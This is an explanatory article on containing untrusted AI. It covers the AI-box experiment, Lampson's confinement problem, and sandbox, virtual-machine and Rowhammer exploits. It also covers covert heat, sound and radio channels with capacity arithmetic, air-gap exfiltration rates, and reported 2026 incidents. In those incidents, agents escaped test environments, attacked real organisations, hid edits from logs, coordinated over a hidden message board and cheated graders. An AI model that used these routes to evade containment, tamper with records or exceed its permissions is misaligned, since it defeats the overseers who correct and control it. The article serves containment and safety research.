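# How a boxed AI might escape without persuading its gatekeeper

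## What an AI box is and what counts as escaping from it

An AI box is an isolated computer system, with few and controlled inputs and outputs, in which researchers run an AI they do not trust. It lets them study the AI or put questions to it while denying it the means to act on the rest of the world. The gatekeeper is the person who talks with the boxed AI and has the authority to release it. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats AI boxing, AI containment and AI confinement as the same thing.

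Many boxing proposals also limit the AI's job. An oracle AI, for example, acts on the world only by answering questions. It has no robot arms or internet connection, and its keepers decide what to do with each answer. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea at length in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). An oracle seems much safer than an AI that acts for itself, but even showing people text carries some risk, according to *AI Boxing (Containment)*, an entry on the website Alignment Forum.

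*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at most intellectual tasks, would have a reason to try to get out of its box almost whatever it wanted. It would have a reason to pass its makers' tests, even a test for a property it lacks, and to take control of the test environment if it could. If it guessed that a world existed outside, it would also have a reason to gain influence there, for instance by copying itself to other computers. The paper expects this of a wide range of motivational systems, though not all. Testing would normally show whether a particular system behaves this way, but a test that could reveal the danger may itself be dangerous, and the box is meant for such tests. In their 2017 paper, Babcock and colleagues describe containment as a tool for testing and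 development, and they do not expect it to keep people safe in the long run.

### The AI-box experiment and its rules

The best-known objection to boxing applies even if the hardware is secure. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, published a web page that opens with an imagined dialogue. One speaker proposes keeping the AI in sealed hardware with a single communication channel to its programmers. The other replies that the hardware's security makes no difference, because an AI cleverer than any human would make its keepers want to release it. When the first speaker insists he could always say no, the other suggests they act out the scenario.

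Yudkowsky did so twice that year, playing the AI while a volunteer played the gatekeeper in a private text chat of at least two hours. The AI's side won if the gatekeeper agreed to release it. He staked 10 dollars against Nathan Russell in March and 20 dollars against David McFadzean in July, payable to the gatekeeper if the AI stayed in. Babcock and colleagues recount that Yudkowsky persuaded people in the gatekeeper's role to let him out despite the money, and that other players later repeated the result. The entry *AI Boxing (Containment)* credits Yudkowsky and another player, Justin Corwin, with success on many but not all occasions. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and nobody else can examine how the releases came about because the players keep the conversations secret.

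The first two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote the full protocol after the second one, and reports that he had kept to the AI's part of it in both. Under that protocol, the AI wins only if the gatekeeper really and voluntarily decides to let it go. The AI does not win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release in answer to some other question. It also does not win if the gatekeeper accepts a complex blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device, a machine that would build things molecule by molecule, or grants it an "input-only" internet connection that can send arbitrary page requests, although a request can carry data out in the requested address. Yudkowsky chose the last two examples because a real AI could obviously use them to get loose.

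The page mentions "Trojan Horse" gifts, which have a hidden function, only in a closing list of variants that somebody might try in future. In the variant with these gifts, the AI could also win by getting the gatekeeper to accept one, and a third party would read the chat to judge whether the gatekeeper had done so. In the standard game, an AI player who has handed over a disguised weapon must still talk the gatekeeper into a release.

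Other rules block further ways to escape. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI, and must have both the right and the physical ability to do so. Yudkowsky notes that a real AI might get out by persuading a night janitor with a mobile phone, but his rules exclude the janitor unless both players agree otherwise beforehand. They also forbid bribes and threats outside the fiction. A harmful answer cannot play out within the game, because the AI's player decides the result of any test. The gatekeeper may not announce, for example, that the AI's cancer cure has killed the patients. The AI's player also decides what the gatekeeper sees when inspecting the AI's source code. Because a human plays the AI, it cannot escape by disturbing a processor or exploiting a software flaw.

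Yudkowsky deliberately ruled out other ways for the AI to win because he wanted to test one strong claim, that a superhuman mind could take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. Later players kept the restriction. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper*, an account by a player who lost, includes the rule that a release obtained by trickery does not count. The games therefore test only persuasion, and a gatekeeper who holds out for two hours has not shown that the box is secure or that a blueprint the AI supplied is safe to build.

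### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists were thinking about leaks from untrusted programs long before anyone staged these games. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs a service, a program written by somebody else, to process confidential data. The service's owner would like to see that data. Lampson asked how to constrain the service so that it can pass information to nobody except the customer who called it.

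Lampson began with two ways a service can harm a customer even when ordinary access controls work perfectly: it may not perform as advertised, or it may leak the customer's data. He saw no general technical remedy for bad performance short of certifying the program, but he noted that the customer at least has the incorrect outputs as evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. His paper deals with leaks and sorts the channels they use into three kinds.

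**Storage channels** are places that the service can write to and that another program can read, at once or later. A file in the owner's directory is the plain case. Lampson also gave a subtler one, in which the service has permission only to read. Many systems refuse to let one program write to a file while another is reading it. The service can exploit this by treating an open file as a one and a closed file as a zero. The owner's program learns which it is by trying to open the file and seeing whether the system refuses. Three files are enough for a steady stream of bits:

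- The service sets a data file to the bit it wants to send, then sets a signal file to show that the bit is ready.
- The owner's program reads the bit and sets a signal file of its own to acknowledge it.
- Both programs clear their signals, and the service goes on to the next bit.

**Legitimate channels** are outputs that the service needs to do its job, such as the bill, which must also be sent to the owner. An AI's keepers create this kind of channel, a permitted channel, when they allow an output on purpose.

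**Covert channels** carry information by means that were not intended to carry any. Lampson's example is the service's effect on the system's load, which another program can measure.

A program would be confined if it could call no other program. Lampson judged this isolation impractical because a program depends on the operating system for nearly everything, and even an innocent request to the operating system can serve as a signal. He proposed combining an operating system that the customer trusts with a principle he named masking, which requires that the customer determine everything the service puts into its legitimate and covert channels. Where masking would take too many resources, the customer can settle for limiting how much the covert channels carry. Lampson did not claim that his examples were complete, and he thought it unlikely that anyone could rigorously identify every channel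 in even a moderately complex system.

Masking works when customers can calculate what the output should be. It suits an oracle AI badly, because people ask an oracle questions they cannot answer themselves. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) explains that a customer who can judge only whether an output looks roughly plausible can no longer mask it. Her only remaining guarantee is that the leak cannot exceed the hidden channel's capacity, in bits per message, multiplied by the number of messages.

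### Confinement applied to AI

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered a "leakproof" arrangement for an AI and doubted that a useful one could exist. Yampolskiy (2012) took up that problem in *Leakproofing the Singularity*. Building on Lampson's terms, he defined the AI confinement problem as the challenge of restricting an AI to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, by legitimate or covert channels, unless the confinement authority has authorised it. An AI that gets around the restriction has escaped. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy illustrates a covert channel with an AI that uses its processor's cooling fan to send Morse code.

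Lampson worried only about data going out, but Yampolskiy's definition covers an "exchange" in either direction, so facts reaching the AI from outside also count. The definition doesn't list Lampson's storage channels separately, but they remain a danger. Babcock and colleagues want their container to stop an AI from reading deleted files in a disk's free space and from storing information that survives from one test to the next.

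The largest difference from Lampson's case is that a boxed AI may have no partner outside. Lampson's service leaks data to its owner, who wants the data, knows the code and is already listening. Without such a partner, a boxed AI must find a receiver or send something that works on a person who doesn't know a message is coming. This makes many hidden signals less useful to it than they were to Lampson's service. The lack of a prearranged partner is less of a protection if the receiver is another AI. Schroeder de Witt argues that two reasoning programs with common knowledge of the world can settle on the same conventions without arranging them beforehand, just as two people who have lost each other in a city may both go to its main station.

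Nick Bostrom divided boxing differently in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), by the kind of barrier. In physical containment, the keepers shut the AI in a container and let it act only through a few chosen devices. According to a summary of his chapter on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), this can fail because an AI might generate radio waves by shuffling electrons inside its own processors, so the keepers would need something like a Faraday cage, a conducting enclosure that blocks such waves. In informational containment, the keepers restrict what flows in and out. In the extreme case, the AI receives text over a teletype, an old text-only terminal, and may answer only "yes" or "no". Keepers can combine the two methods, but Bostrom thought perfect isolation virtually impossible, because any contact with a human being compromises it. *Superintelligence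 13*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter, restates his point that an AI must interact with the world to be useful, so the keepers can't simply cut off contact.

### Three meanings of escape

Bostrom's division concerns barriers and leaves open what has to get past them. Writers on boxing use "escape" for three different events.

People often use "escape" to mean that a copy of the AI ends up running on another computer, where its keepers cannot watch it or switch it off. The phrase "letting the AI out" and the worry about self-copying both suggest this picture.

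In Lampson's tradition, an escape occurs when information the program holds, or a message it produces, reaches a person or machine that the keepers did not approve, even though the program itself stays in the box.

An AI can also be said to escape if it stays in the box but changes what happens outside without its keepers' permission. Babcock and colleagues come close to this sense when they define containment as keeping the AI from tampering with its environment without authorisation. Their definition also includes the integrity of what researchers observe during a test, which shows how escape can begin inside the box. An AI that falsifies its own log files has sent nothing out, but if the researchers then trust the logs and connect the machine to a network, the AI has still influenced them.

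These events can occur separately. A program is itself data, so a copy cannot leave unless a great deal of information does, and a slow enough channel may prevent that in practice. Information can leave without influencing anything, as when nobody receives a signal the program sends. Influence may need very little information. Schroeder de Witt points out that limiting the number of leaked bits does not limit the harm. His examples are confidential records. Whether a person has a certain diagnosis, or is likely to default on a loan, is a single bit, and a sender who picks the right bit may do most of the damage that leaking the whole record could do. He is writing about a program with a partner outside, but a lone AI's one-bit answer can also have large consequences, for example when the question is whether to start a reactor.

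### A boxed AI whose plan people carry out

The definitions are hardest to apply when nothing seems to breach the box. Suppose an oracle AI never leaves its machine and emits no hidden signal. Its keepers ask how to manufacture some material, and it replies with a blueprint like the one in Yudkowsky's rules. They build the device it describes, which then does something the AI intended but they did not.

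The program has not left its box, so in the most common sense of the word it has not escaped. Nor has the AI won under Yudkowsky's rules. By Lampson's account there has been no leak, since the answer went to the people who asked for it. The keepers have instead suffered a harm that Lampson set aside, a service that does not perform as advertised. He could set it aside partly because a cheated customer keeps the bad output as proof and can claim restitution, but that helps little when the output is itself the damage.

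Yampolskiy's definition doesn't settle whether this was an escape, because that depends on what the keepers authorised. If they authorised the AI to send a piece of text, it did so and broke no rule. But the device's hidden function went beyond what they authorised if that was an answer to their question.

The broader reading is better because the narrow one excludes the best-known example in the literature, the AI-box experiment. Yudkowsky's gatekeeper has the right to release the AI, so on the narrow reading an AI that talks its way out has left with permission and has not escaped. Anyone who counts that case as an escape already accepts that consent obtained by manipulation does not authorise what follows. The same principle applies to the blueprint, because the AI deliberately misled its keepers about the device they agreed to.

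It is therefore useful to define an escape broadly, as any unauthorised passage of information or influence out of the box, whether or not the program leaves the machine. Not every effect of a boxed AI is an escape under this definition. If the keepers understand a plan, want its result and carry it out, they are using the oracle for the purpose they built it to serve. An honest mistake in a blueprint may be harmful, but it is not a good example of escape either, because the AI did not aim at the effect.

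Many plans fall somewhere between the open plan and the disguised one, where the keepers approve a plan without being able to check it. Bostrom expected this to be common. According to the IEET summary, he doubted that people could tell whether the outcomes a superintelligent AI produced were good for them. Such approval authorises something, but it is hard to say how much, and no definition of escape will separate these cases sharply.

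### The main texts

The early literature came from computer security, philosophy and informal argument online, and its writers considered different ways an AI might escape. Of the seven texts below, only Yudkowsky's page deals solely with persuasion.

| Year | Text | Route it stressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Lampson | Leaks from an ordinary program through storage, permitted outputs and effects on the system's load |
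| 2002 | Yudkowsky | Persuasion of the gatekeeper over a text channel |
| 2010 | Chalmers | Leakage of information between an AI and the people who observe it |
| 2012 | Yampolskiy | Legitimate and covert channels, together with manipulation of the staff |
| 2012 | Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom | The answers of an oracle AI and their effect on the people who ask |
| 2014 | Bostrom | Radio signals, and the human being at the end of the permitted channel |
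| 2016 | Babcock and colleagues | Flaws in the software and hardware that make up the box |

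## Exploiting flaws in the software and hardware of the box

An AI may be able to escape a badly built box without communicating with its gatekeeper. Every box has several layers. The innermost is the AI's own program, which relies on libraries, ready-made code that other people wrote. Both run under an operating system, which controls the files and devices they can use. Keepers often run that operating system inside a virtual machine, software that imitates a complete computer, so that the AI never deals directly with the real one. The hardware is the bottom layer. A mistake in any layer may let a program do something the layer should prevent. Security researchers call such a mistake a vulnerability, or a zero-day if the product's makers do not yet know about it.

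In their 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues drew a container of this kind, with arrows showing how an AI could get from one layer to another. In their design, an AI can attack an outer layer only after breaking the layers inside it. But they considered it most important to defend against two routes that start from the AI's outputs and skip several layers at once. If the keepers ask for a picture, for instance, the AI might supply one that exploits a flaw in the software that opens it. Even plain text is not entirely safe, since slides by Babcock and colleagues list past flaws in terminal programs, which display text, that let the text run commands on the reader's computer.

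### An AI that plays Super Mario

The main example in the 2016 paper is an AI with no interest in freedom. Its developers train it to play Super Mario Brothers and reward it only for a high score. It is about as capable as a very clever person, so it explores the game thoroughly and finds bugs. A human player sees a bug as a fault in the game, but the AI has no reason to distinguish bugs from intended features, since they are as much a part of its world as electricity is of ours.

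Human players have already used bugs in a Mario game to run their own code. An AI that did the same could set its score to the largest number that fits in the game's four-byte score field, 2³¹ − 1, or about 2.1 billion. Some test software copies the score into a field that holds larger numbers before passing it to the AI. An AI that took control of this software could record a far higher score, so it would have a reason to look for a way out of the simulated console and into the computer running it. If it succeeded, it would have broken out of two restricted environments and raised its score enormously each time. From the host computer, it might discover the internet and, through it, many other Mario games with low scores.

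Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that what happened next might be harmless. The story also makes a large assumption, that the AI already knows how computers work or can figure it out. A program that learns only by trial and error inside a game is very unlikely to stumble on a flaw in the computer outside it. With that knowledge, the AI needs no hostility towards its keepers, only the scoring rule and some ordinary bugs.

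### Six requirements for a container

Babcock and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to treat a running AI as a series of predictable steps, each of which depends only on its stated inputs and changes nothing except its stated outputs. Real computers depart from this ideal in many ways. The paper sets six requirements to rule the departures out:

- The container blocks every input and output that the developers did not intend, from an internet connection to radio interference.
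- Log files and debugging tools show the computation that really took place, and the AI has no direct control over them.
- Developers can build in reliable checks, including tripwires that shut the AI down when something goes wrong. The AI can neither remove these nor examine them in detail.
- Running the AI again on the same inputs gives the same result, so that researchers can reproduce odd behaviour and study it.
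- After a test, the keepers can restore the hardware to a clean state. The AI therefore never gets the kind of access that would let it rewrite firmware, the software built into devices.
- Tests that run at the same time, or on the same hardware, cannot pass information to one another.

An air gap meets only part of the first requirement. It doesn't protect the logs or the hardware from tampering, and developers may bridge it themselves to get around a technical problem. In their slides, Babcock and colleagues expected researchers to run all such experiments on network-connected computers because their work would require the connection. The likely compromise was a set of routers that limit where the AI's messages can go. No software available in 2016 met all six requirements, although in their paper Babcock and colleagues thought developers could build a container that did, mostly from existing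 tools.

### Where languages, sandboxes and virtual machines fall short

The programming language provides the first protection. A program with no instruction to use the network should never make a network connection, however clever it is. But a lot of software is in languages such as C++, in which common programming errors corrupt the computer's memory, and an attacker can sometimes use the corruption to take control of the program.

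A boxed AI could exploit a flaw in its own software. Suppose it has two components, and the second sets aside a fixed amount of memory for messages from the first. If the second component doesn't check the length of a message, one that is too long will overwrite whatever is stored next to it, which programmers call a buffer overflow. An AI that could steer its own internal messages might then run code of its choice "by thinking certain thoughts", as Babcock and colleagues put it. They also imagine an AI that "thinks about" a number too large for the space its program allots to it. Keepers who watched only the AI's answers would notice nothing. The AI would still be inside the box's other layers, but it could run any code it liked to attack them.

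Languages such as Rust and Haskell prevent many memory errors, but programs written in them usually call libraries written in less safe languages. Developers of machine-learning libraries have also tended to put speed before security.

The second protection is a sandbox provided by the operating system. The developers list the files and other resources a program needs, and the operating system blocks its access to everything else. This is a real obstacle, but the operating system is also a large program with flaws, and researchers were still finding ways around such sandboxes when the paper appeared.

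Virtual machines add another barrier, but they have had flaws that let a program inside reach the host computer. Graphics processors, which do most of the arithmetic in modern AI, add to the risk. Babcock and colleagues note that these chips share memory with the host but lack the protections of ordinary processors. The slides quote a former Nvidia developer who put the size of a graphics driver, the software that operates the chip, at a million lines of code or more.

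In 2017 Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of known vulnerabilities. Every major sandbox and virtual machine they looked up had a critical vulnerability discovered within the previous two years. Known flaws are usually repaired, so this doesn't prove that any of the products was open to attack on a given day, but the steady rate of discovery suggests that many more flaws remain. Babcock and colleagues thought developers could probably fix all the flaws that people can easily find, but saw no reason to believe that this would stop an intelligence greater than ours.

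### Rowhammer

Even perfect software can fail if the hardware does not behave as its programmers assumed. Memory chips store each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. Reading one row should leave the others unchanged, but in many chips, opening and closing the same row many thousands of times in quick succession causes an electrical disturbance that can change bits in neighbouring rows. A program can use this effect, called Rowhammer, to change bits in rows it has no permission to touch.

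The first detailed study of Rowhammer came out in 2014. Mutlu (2023) recalls in *Retrospective* that a program with no special privileges could flip bits on real computers. According to *RowHammer* (2019), the study found the fault in 110 of 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers. Researchers at Google built the first working attack in 2015. That year another group flipped bits from JavaScript, the language of web pages, which gives programs no direct access to the computer's memory.

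Rowhammer matters for boxing because it can make a box fail even when every line of its code is correct. The language, the operating system and the virtual machine all depend on memory keeping what was last written to it, so a single hardware fault can weaken several layers at once.

Rowhammer has proved difficult to fix. Chip makers added defences to a later generation of memory and claimed it was free of the problem, but in 2020 Mutlu and his colleagues showed how to get past them. In 2023 he still knew of no solution that was both efficient and completely secure. *GPUHammer* (2025) extended the attack to the memory of graphics cards. The physics is also not fully settled. Existing models predicted that one form of hammering would mostly turn ones into zeros, but bits in real chips flipped in both directions, and *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) revised the models to explain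 why.

How well a boxed AI could exploit Rowhammer depends on what it can run. A neural network that only performs a fixed sequence of arithmetic has little control over which rows of memory its computer opens, while an AI that can write and run its own programs has much more.

### Defence in depth, tripwires and formal verification

Babcock and colleagues' main answer to such flaws was defence in depth, in which several barriers overlap so that a flaw in one doesn't open the whole box. If three barriers each had a one-in-ten chance of failing, and failed independently, all three would fail together only once in a thousand cases. This calculation understates the risk, because an intelligent attacker searches for flaws and because barriers that share hardware or software can fail together. To make shared failures less likely, the 2017 paper recommends mechanisms that are unlike one another.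 Extra barriers also slow developers down and inconvenience them, and the 2016 paper grades containment as light, medium or heavy by how much it burdens them.

The paper combines the barriers with tripwires. An AI that has to break several layers in turn may set off an alarm at the first, and the keepers can shut it down before it reaches the next. Tripwires help even against unknown flaws, since they can respond to what the AI does after it gets through. The slides distinguish technical tripwires, such as a check that the program's data are intact, from semantic ones, such as a check that the AI is not planning to take over the world. Developers could already build technical tripwires, but semantic ones depended on how future AIs would work. Either kind is useless if the keepers leave it switched off or ignore it.

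A more ambitious approach is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. This can rule out whole classes of error. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes verifying the hypervisor, the program that controls a virtual machine, for a box meant to hold very dangerous AIs. The paper cites earlier projects that proved hypervisors free of buffer overflows and several other kinds of fault. Such proofs take a lot of work, so the design keeps the hypervisor small. It also gives the hypervisor its own processor cores and memory, with no wiring through which the AI's cores could reach them. This separation should also protect the hypervisor from Rowhammer if its memory and the AI's are on different chips.

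Verifying software removes one large source of flaws, but the proof holds only if the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. Mickens and colleagues therefore list the special chips in their design as trusted, along with its physical safeguards and a misbehaviour-detection program that they leave others to supply. They only partly trust the human administrators, who must vote on important decisions. Inspectors must check the machines from time to time, in case the AI has persuaded a technician to alter one. If everything else fails, the keepers can disconnect the network cables by remote control or flood the data centre.

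### Three test environments that failed in 2026

In 2026 two leading AI companies reported that their models had escaped from test environments. The models were acting as AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands on a computer. In 2016 Babcock and colleagues had to ask how a boxed AI could come to run code of its choice. Developers now give agents a computer to run code on and put the box around that computer, while the model itself runs on other machines. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox therefore does not take the model with it. None of the test environments had an air gap, so the cases provide no evidence of how well an air gap would work.

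**Claude Mythos Preview.** In the first case, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a secured computer that could reach only a few chosen online services. A simulated user told the model to try to break out and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher, who was not expecting the message. It also posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

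Anthropic concluded that the model had a potentially dangerous ability to get around safeguards, but had not fully escaped containment. The model had not shown it could reach its own weights, the numbers that make it up, which it would need to run independently. The posts count as an escape in the broad sense used here, but the email hardly does, because the tester had asked for it.

Anthropic also reported rare cases relevant to the need for trustworthy logs. In one, an early version found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then kept the edits out of the record of changes. The company was fairly confident that the model was taking forbidden shortcuts on users' tasks and had no hidden goal. Anthropic had tested the model for 24 hours before releasing it to its own staff, but discovered the most worrying behaviour only later, by monitoring the model in use.

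**Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.** After OpenAI disclosed a breach of its own in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into the systems of real organisations. The six runs affected three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment.

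The three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It recognised in all four of its runs that the systems were real, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. It had reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
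- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, concluded later in the run that the target was real, and stopped of its own accord.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", and found no sign that a model had pursued a goal of its own. That is a fair account of how the models reached the internet, since they had no barrier to break, but a less convincing one of what they did there. Opus 4.7 had the evidence it needed and continued anyway, and Anthropic itself criticised the lengths to which Mythos 5 had gone. The keepers had also failed to meet the 2016 paper's first requirement, to know exactly what the system can interact with. Neither company noticed the open connection until the review in July, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

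**OpenAI and Hugging Face.** In the remaining case, agents broke out of a working barrier although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents must attack a given piece of software and retrieve a secret string from it. The agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, worked in virtual computers with no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) described the environment as "highly isolated", but the agents could reach one outside service, which supplied software packages and was connected to the internet. They got online by exploiting a zero-day in that service, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's solutions.

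Their motive was similar to the Mario player's. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents' discussions were about the 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Most agents had already obtained the secret string by cheating. They kept going because they had read the test's published code and inferred that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

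The box failed several of the six requirements. Agents that were supposed to work separately used the package service as a message board. One OpenAI team noticed this, along with forbidden internet access, in late May, but the leaders of the security response to an outage in early July did not know about the board. Their staff unintentionally erased it when they rebuilt the service, and by 8 July the agents had made a new one. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages there and roughly 700 took part in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which cites a review by the research institute METR. The box also lacked tripwires. OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the software would have raised the alarm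 more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

OpenAI blamed both its own security and the models' training. During training, agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training process had rewarded them for it. OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

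OpenAI has since begun to rebuild its test environments so that one compromised service cannot by itself give an agent internet access, the kind of defence in depth that Babcock and colleagues recommended. The British government's AI Security Institute has also built a benchmark, described in *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, on which models often escaped from badly configured sandboxes but failed the hardest scenarios. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) still expect similar incidents as agents become more capable, even with better security controls. Some agents found the message board, described the attack in their reasoning as unethical, and declined to join it, which gives some support to the idea that agents' dispositions matter as well as the barriers around them.

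## Signals sent through heat, sound, radio and timing

Even with flawless software and no network connection, a boxed computer gives off heat, sound and faint radio waves, and its power use varies. All of these effects depend partly on what it is computing, so an AI that can choose its own computations could vary these effects on purpose. Someone outside with the right instrument could then read the variations as a message.

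### Covert channels and side channels

Security researchers distinguish covert channels from side channels by whether the leak is deliberate. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a review of security in neurotechnology, describes a covert channel as one in which a compromised device deliberately encodes information and transmits it through a physical property not meant for communication. A side channel needs no compromised device, because an observer learns something from the traces a program leaves in normal operation, such as how long a calculation took.

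The same physical effect can serve as a side channel or a covert channel. If a processor happens to run hotter on one kind of problem than on another, a spy with a thermometer can use that side channel to learn which kind it is working on. If the program runs pointless calculations to heat the processor in a pattern the spy will recognise, it is using a covert channel. Programmers can often close a side channel by rewriting the program, for instance so that it takes the same time whatever secret it handles. Such a fix won't stop a program that leaks deliberately, because the program can vary its behaviour in another way.

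The AI literature does not always distinguish side channels from covert channels. Babcock and colleagues require that AIs under test should not be able to open "information side-channels to communicate with each other", but AIs that communicate on purpose are using covert channels. Yampolskiy defines covert channels as ones that the designers of the confinement system did not anticipate and that were not intended for information transfer. The first condition is awkward because his own example, sending Morse code through the cooling fan, has been in print for years. Designers can now anticipate it, but it would work just as well as before. Lampson's definition has only the second condition, so it avoids this problem.

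In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that outsiders can learn about an AI through side channels such as its power consumption, its use of the processor and memory, or the traces it leaves after a shutdown. An AI that expects people to look at these could turn them into covert channels by changing its behavior to influence the observers. It might, for example, "malfunction" in whatever way makes people most likely to switch it on again.

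### The examples used in the debate

Yampolskiy's fan example assumes that the AI controls the fan, but the AI may not need direct control. Most computers speed up their fans when the processor gets hot, and an AI could heat the processor by doing more computation. The signal would be slow and crude, but anyone in the room could hear it.

Lampson also mentioned a timing channel slower than a program's effect on the system's load. If the service's owner pays for the computer time, the service can signal to the owner through the amount it uses. Lampson's remedy was to have the customer pay. An oracle AI could similarly send signals by varying how long it takes to answer, and its keepers could prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed hour.

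Later writers repeat the radio example most often. According to the IEET summary, Bostrom's version is that the AI could use radio waves from its processors to manipulate devices. Babcock and colleagues make the more modest claim that an AI could communicate with outside observers by adjusting details of its computation. Communicating this way would require only a faint signal and someone listening for it. To manipulate a device, the AI would have to produce a signal strong enough for the device to pick up, in a form the device accepts as a command.

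In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), Paul Christiano observed that computation produces heat and electromagnetic radiation whatever the keepers do, and thought it hard to say what a superintelligence could do with them. Because he made no specific prediction, his worry is difficult to refute or weigh, and the better-defined claims above are easier to test.

### How a very weak signal can carry a message

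Any signal of this kind would be weak, and a server room is full of other machines producing heat and noise. In 1973 Lampson considered a similar problem, a channel made from a program's effect on the computer's performance. He accepted that the channel would be noisy, but argued that codes from information theory could get a message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly, however small the effect was, as long as it was not zero.

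The simplest error-correcting code is repetition. Suppose a program signals a one or a zero by slightly changing its load, and the receiver misreads the signal 49% of the time. A single reading is almost useless. But if the program sends the same bit about 13,500 times and the receiver goes with the majority of the readings, it will get the bit right about 99 times in 100. The random errors largely cancel out, while the small bias towards the right answer builds up.

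Repetition wastes time, and cleverer codes do better by spreading a whole message over many readings. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, proved in 1948 that there is a limit to how well any code can do. For a channel that carries one of two symbols at a time, and swaps each for the other at random with probability *p*, the capacity in bits per use is

*C* = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

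The capacity falls from one bit per use when *p* is 0 to zero when *p* is one half, where the received symbols are no better than coin tosses. At an error rate of 49%, the formula gives about 0.00029 bits per use, so a message of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of ordinary text, needs at least 3.5 million uses. At ten uses a second, that takes about four days.

Lampson's argument is therefore correct, but an effect that is "not zero" may still be useless in practice. When the error rate is near one half, capacity falls with the square of the bias, so a signal with a tenth of the bias takes a hundred times as long to deliver the same message. If the error rate rises from 49% to 49.9%, the message takes about 400 days instead of four. At 49.99%, it takes about 110 years.

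Keepers can therefore weaken a channel and limit how long the AI runs, rather than silence the channel completely. If the AI used the channel ten times a second with a 49% error rate, it could send at most 249 bits in a day. That is far too little for a copy of the AI, but it is nearly enough for a 256-bit encryption key, and a few well-chosen bits can do harm.

The calculation also makes assumptions that favour the sender. The receiver must know the code and when each symbol begins. The sender must know roughly how noisy the channel is, or it will choose a code that is too weak. Lampson's service and its owner could arrange all this in advance, but a boxed AI may have nobody to arrange it with.

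### What researchers have sent across air gaps

Security researchers have tested many of these signals on real computers. Mordechai Guri, an Israeli computer scientist, and his colleagues have done much of this work. In a typical experiment, the researchers put a program on a computer with no network connection, have it send data through a physical effect, and measure how fast a receiver can recover the data.

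*SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) compiles the reported rates of several such channels and adds a new one. *Talking to the Airgap* (Staat, Davidovich and Paar, 2025) gives distances for two of them. The table lists each channel's fastest reported rate. Guri and his colleagues built the first five.

| Signal | Year | Fastest rate | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat from the processor | 2015 | 8 bits an hour | Temperature sensor in a computer up to 0.4 metres away |
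| Radio waves from USB wiring | 2016 | 640 bits a second | Radio receiver nearby |
| High-pitched sound from loudspeakers | 2018 | 166 bits a second | Loudspeakers or headphones used as microphones, up to 8 metres away |
| Changes in mains current | 2019 | 1,000 bits a second | Current sensor on the power line |
| Magnetic field of the processor | 2021 | 5 bits a second | Magnetic sensor in a nearby smartphone |
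| Sound from a computer's internal speaker | 2023 | 20 bits a second | Microphone |
| Power control of USB devices | 2026 | 1 bit a second | Phone on the same cable, or a person or camera in sight of the device |

The receiver can be an ordinary object. AirHopper, another of Guri's methods, sends FM radio signals to a nearby mobile phone, and LED-it-GO flashes a hard drive's activity light. *SmartAttack* (2025), which describes both methods, proposes a smartwatch as the receiver. Banning laboratory equipment would therefore not be enough to keep receivers out of the room.

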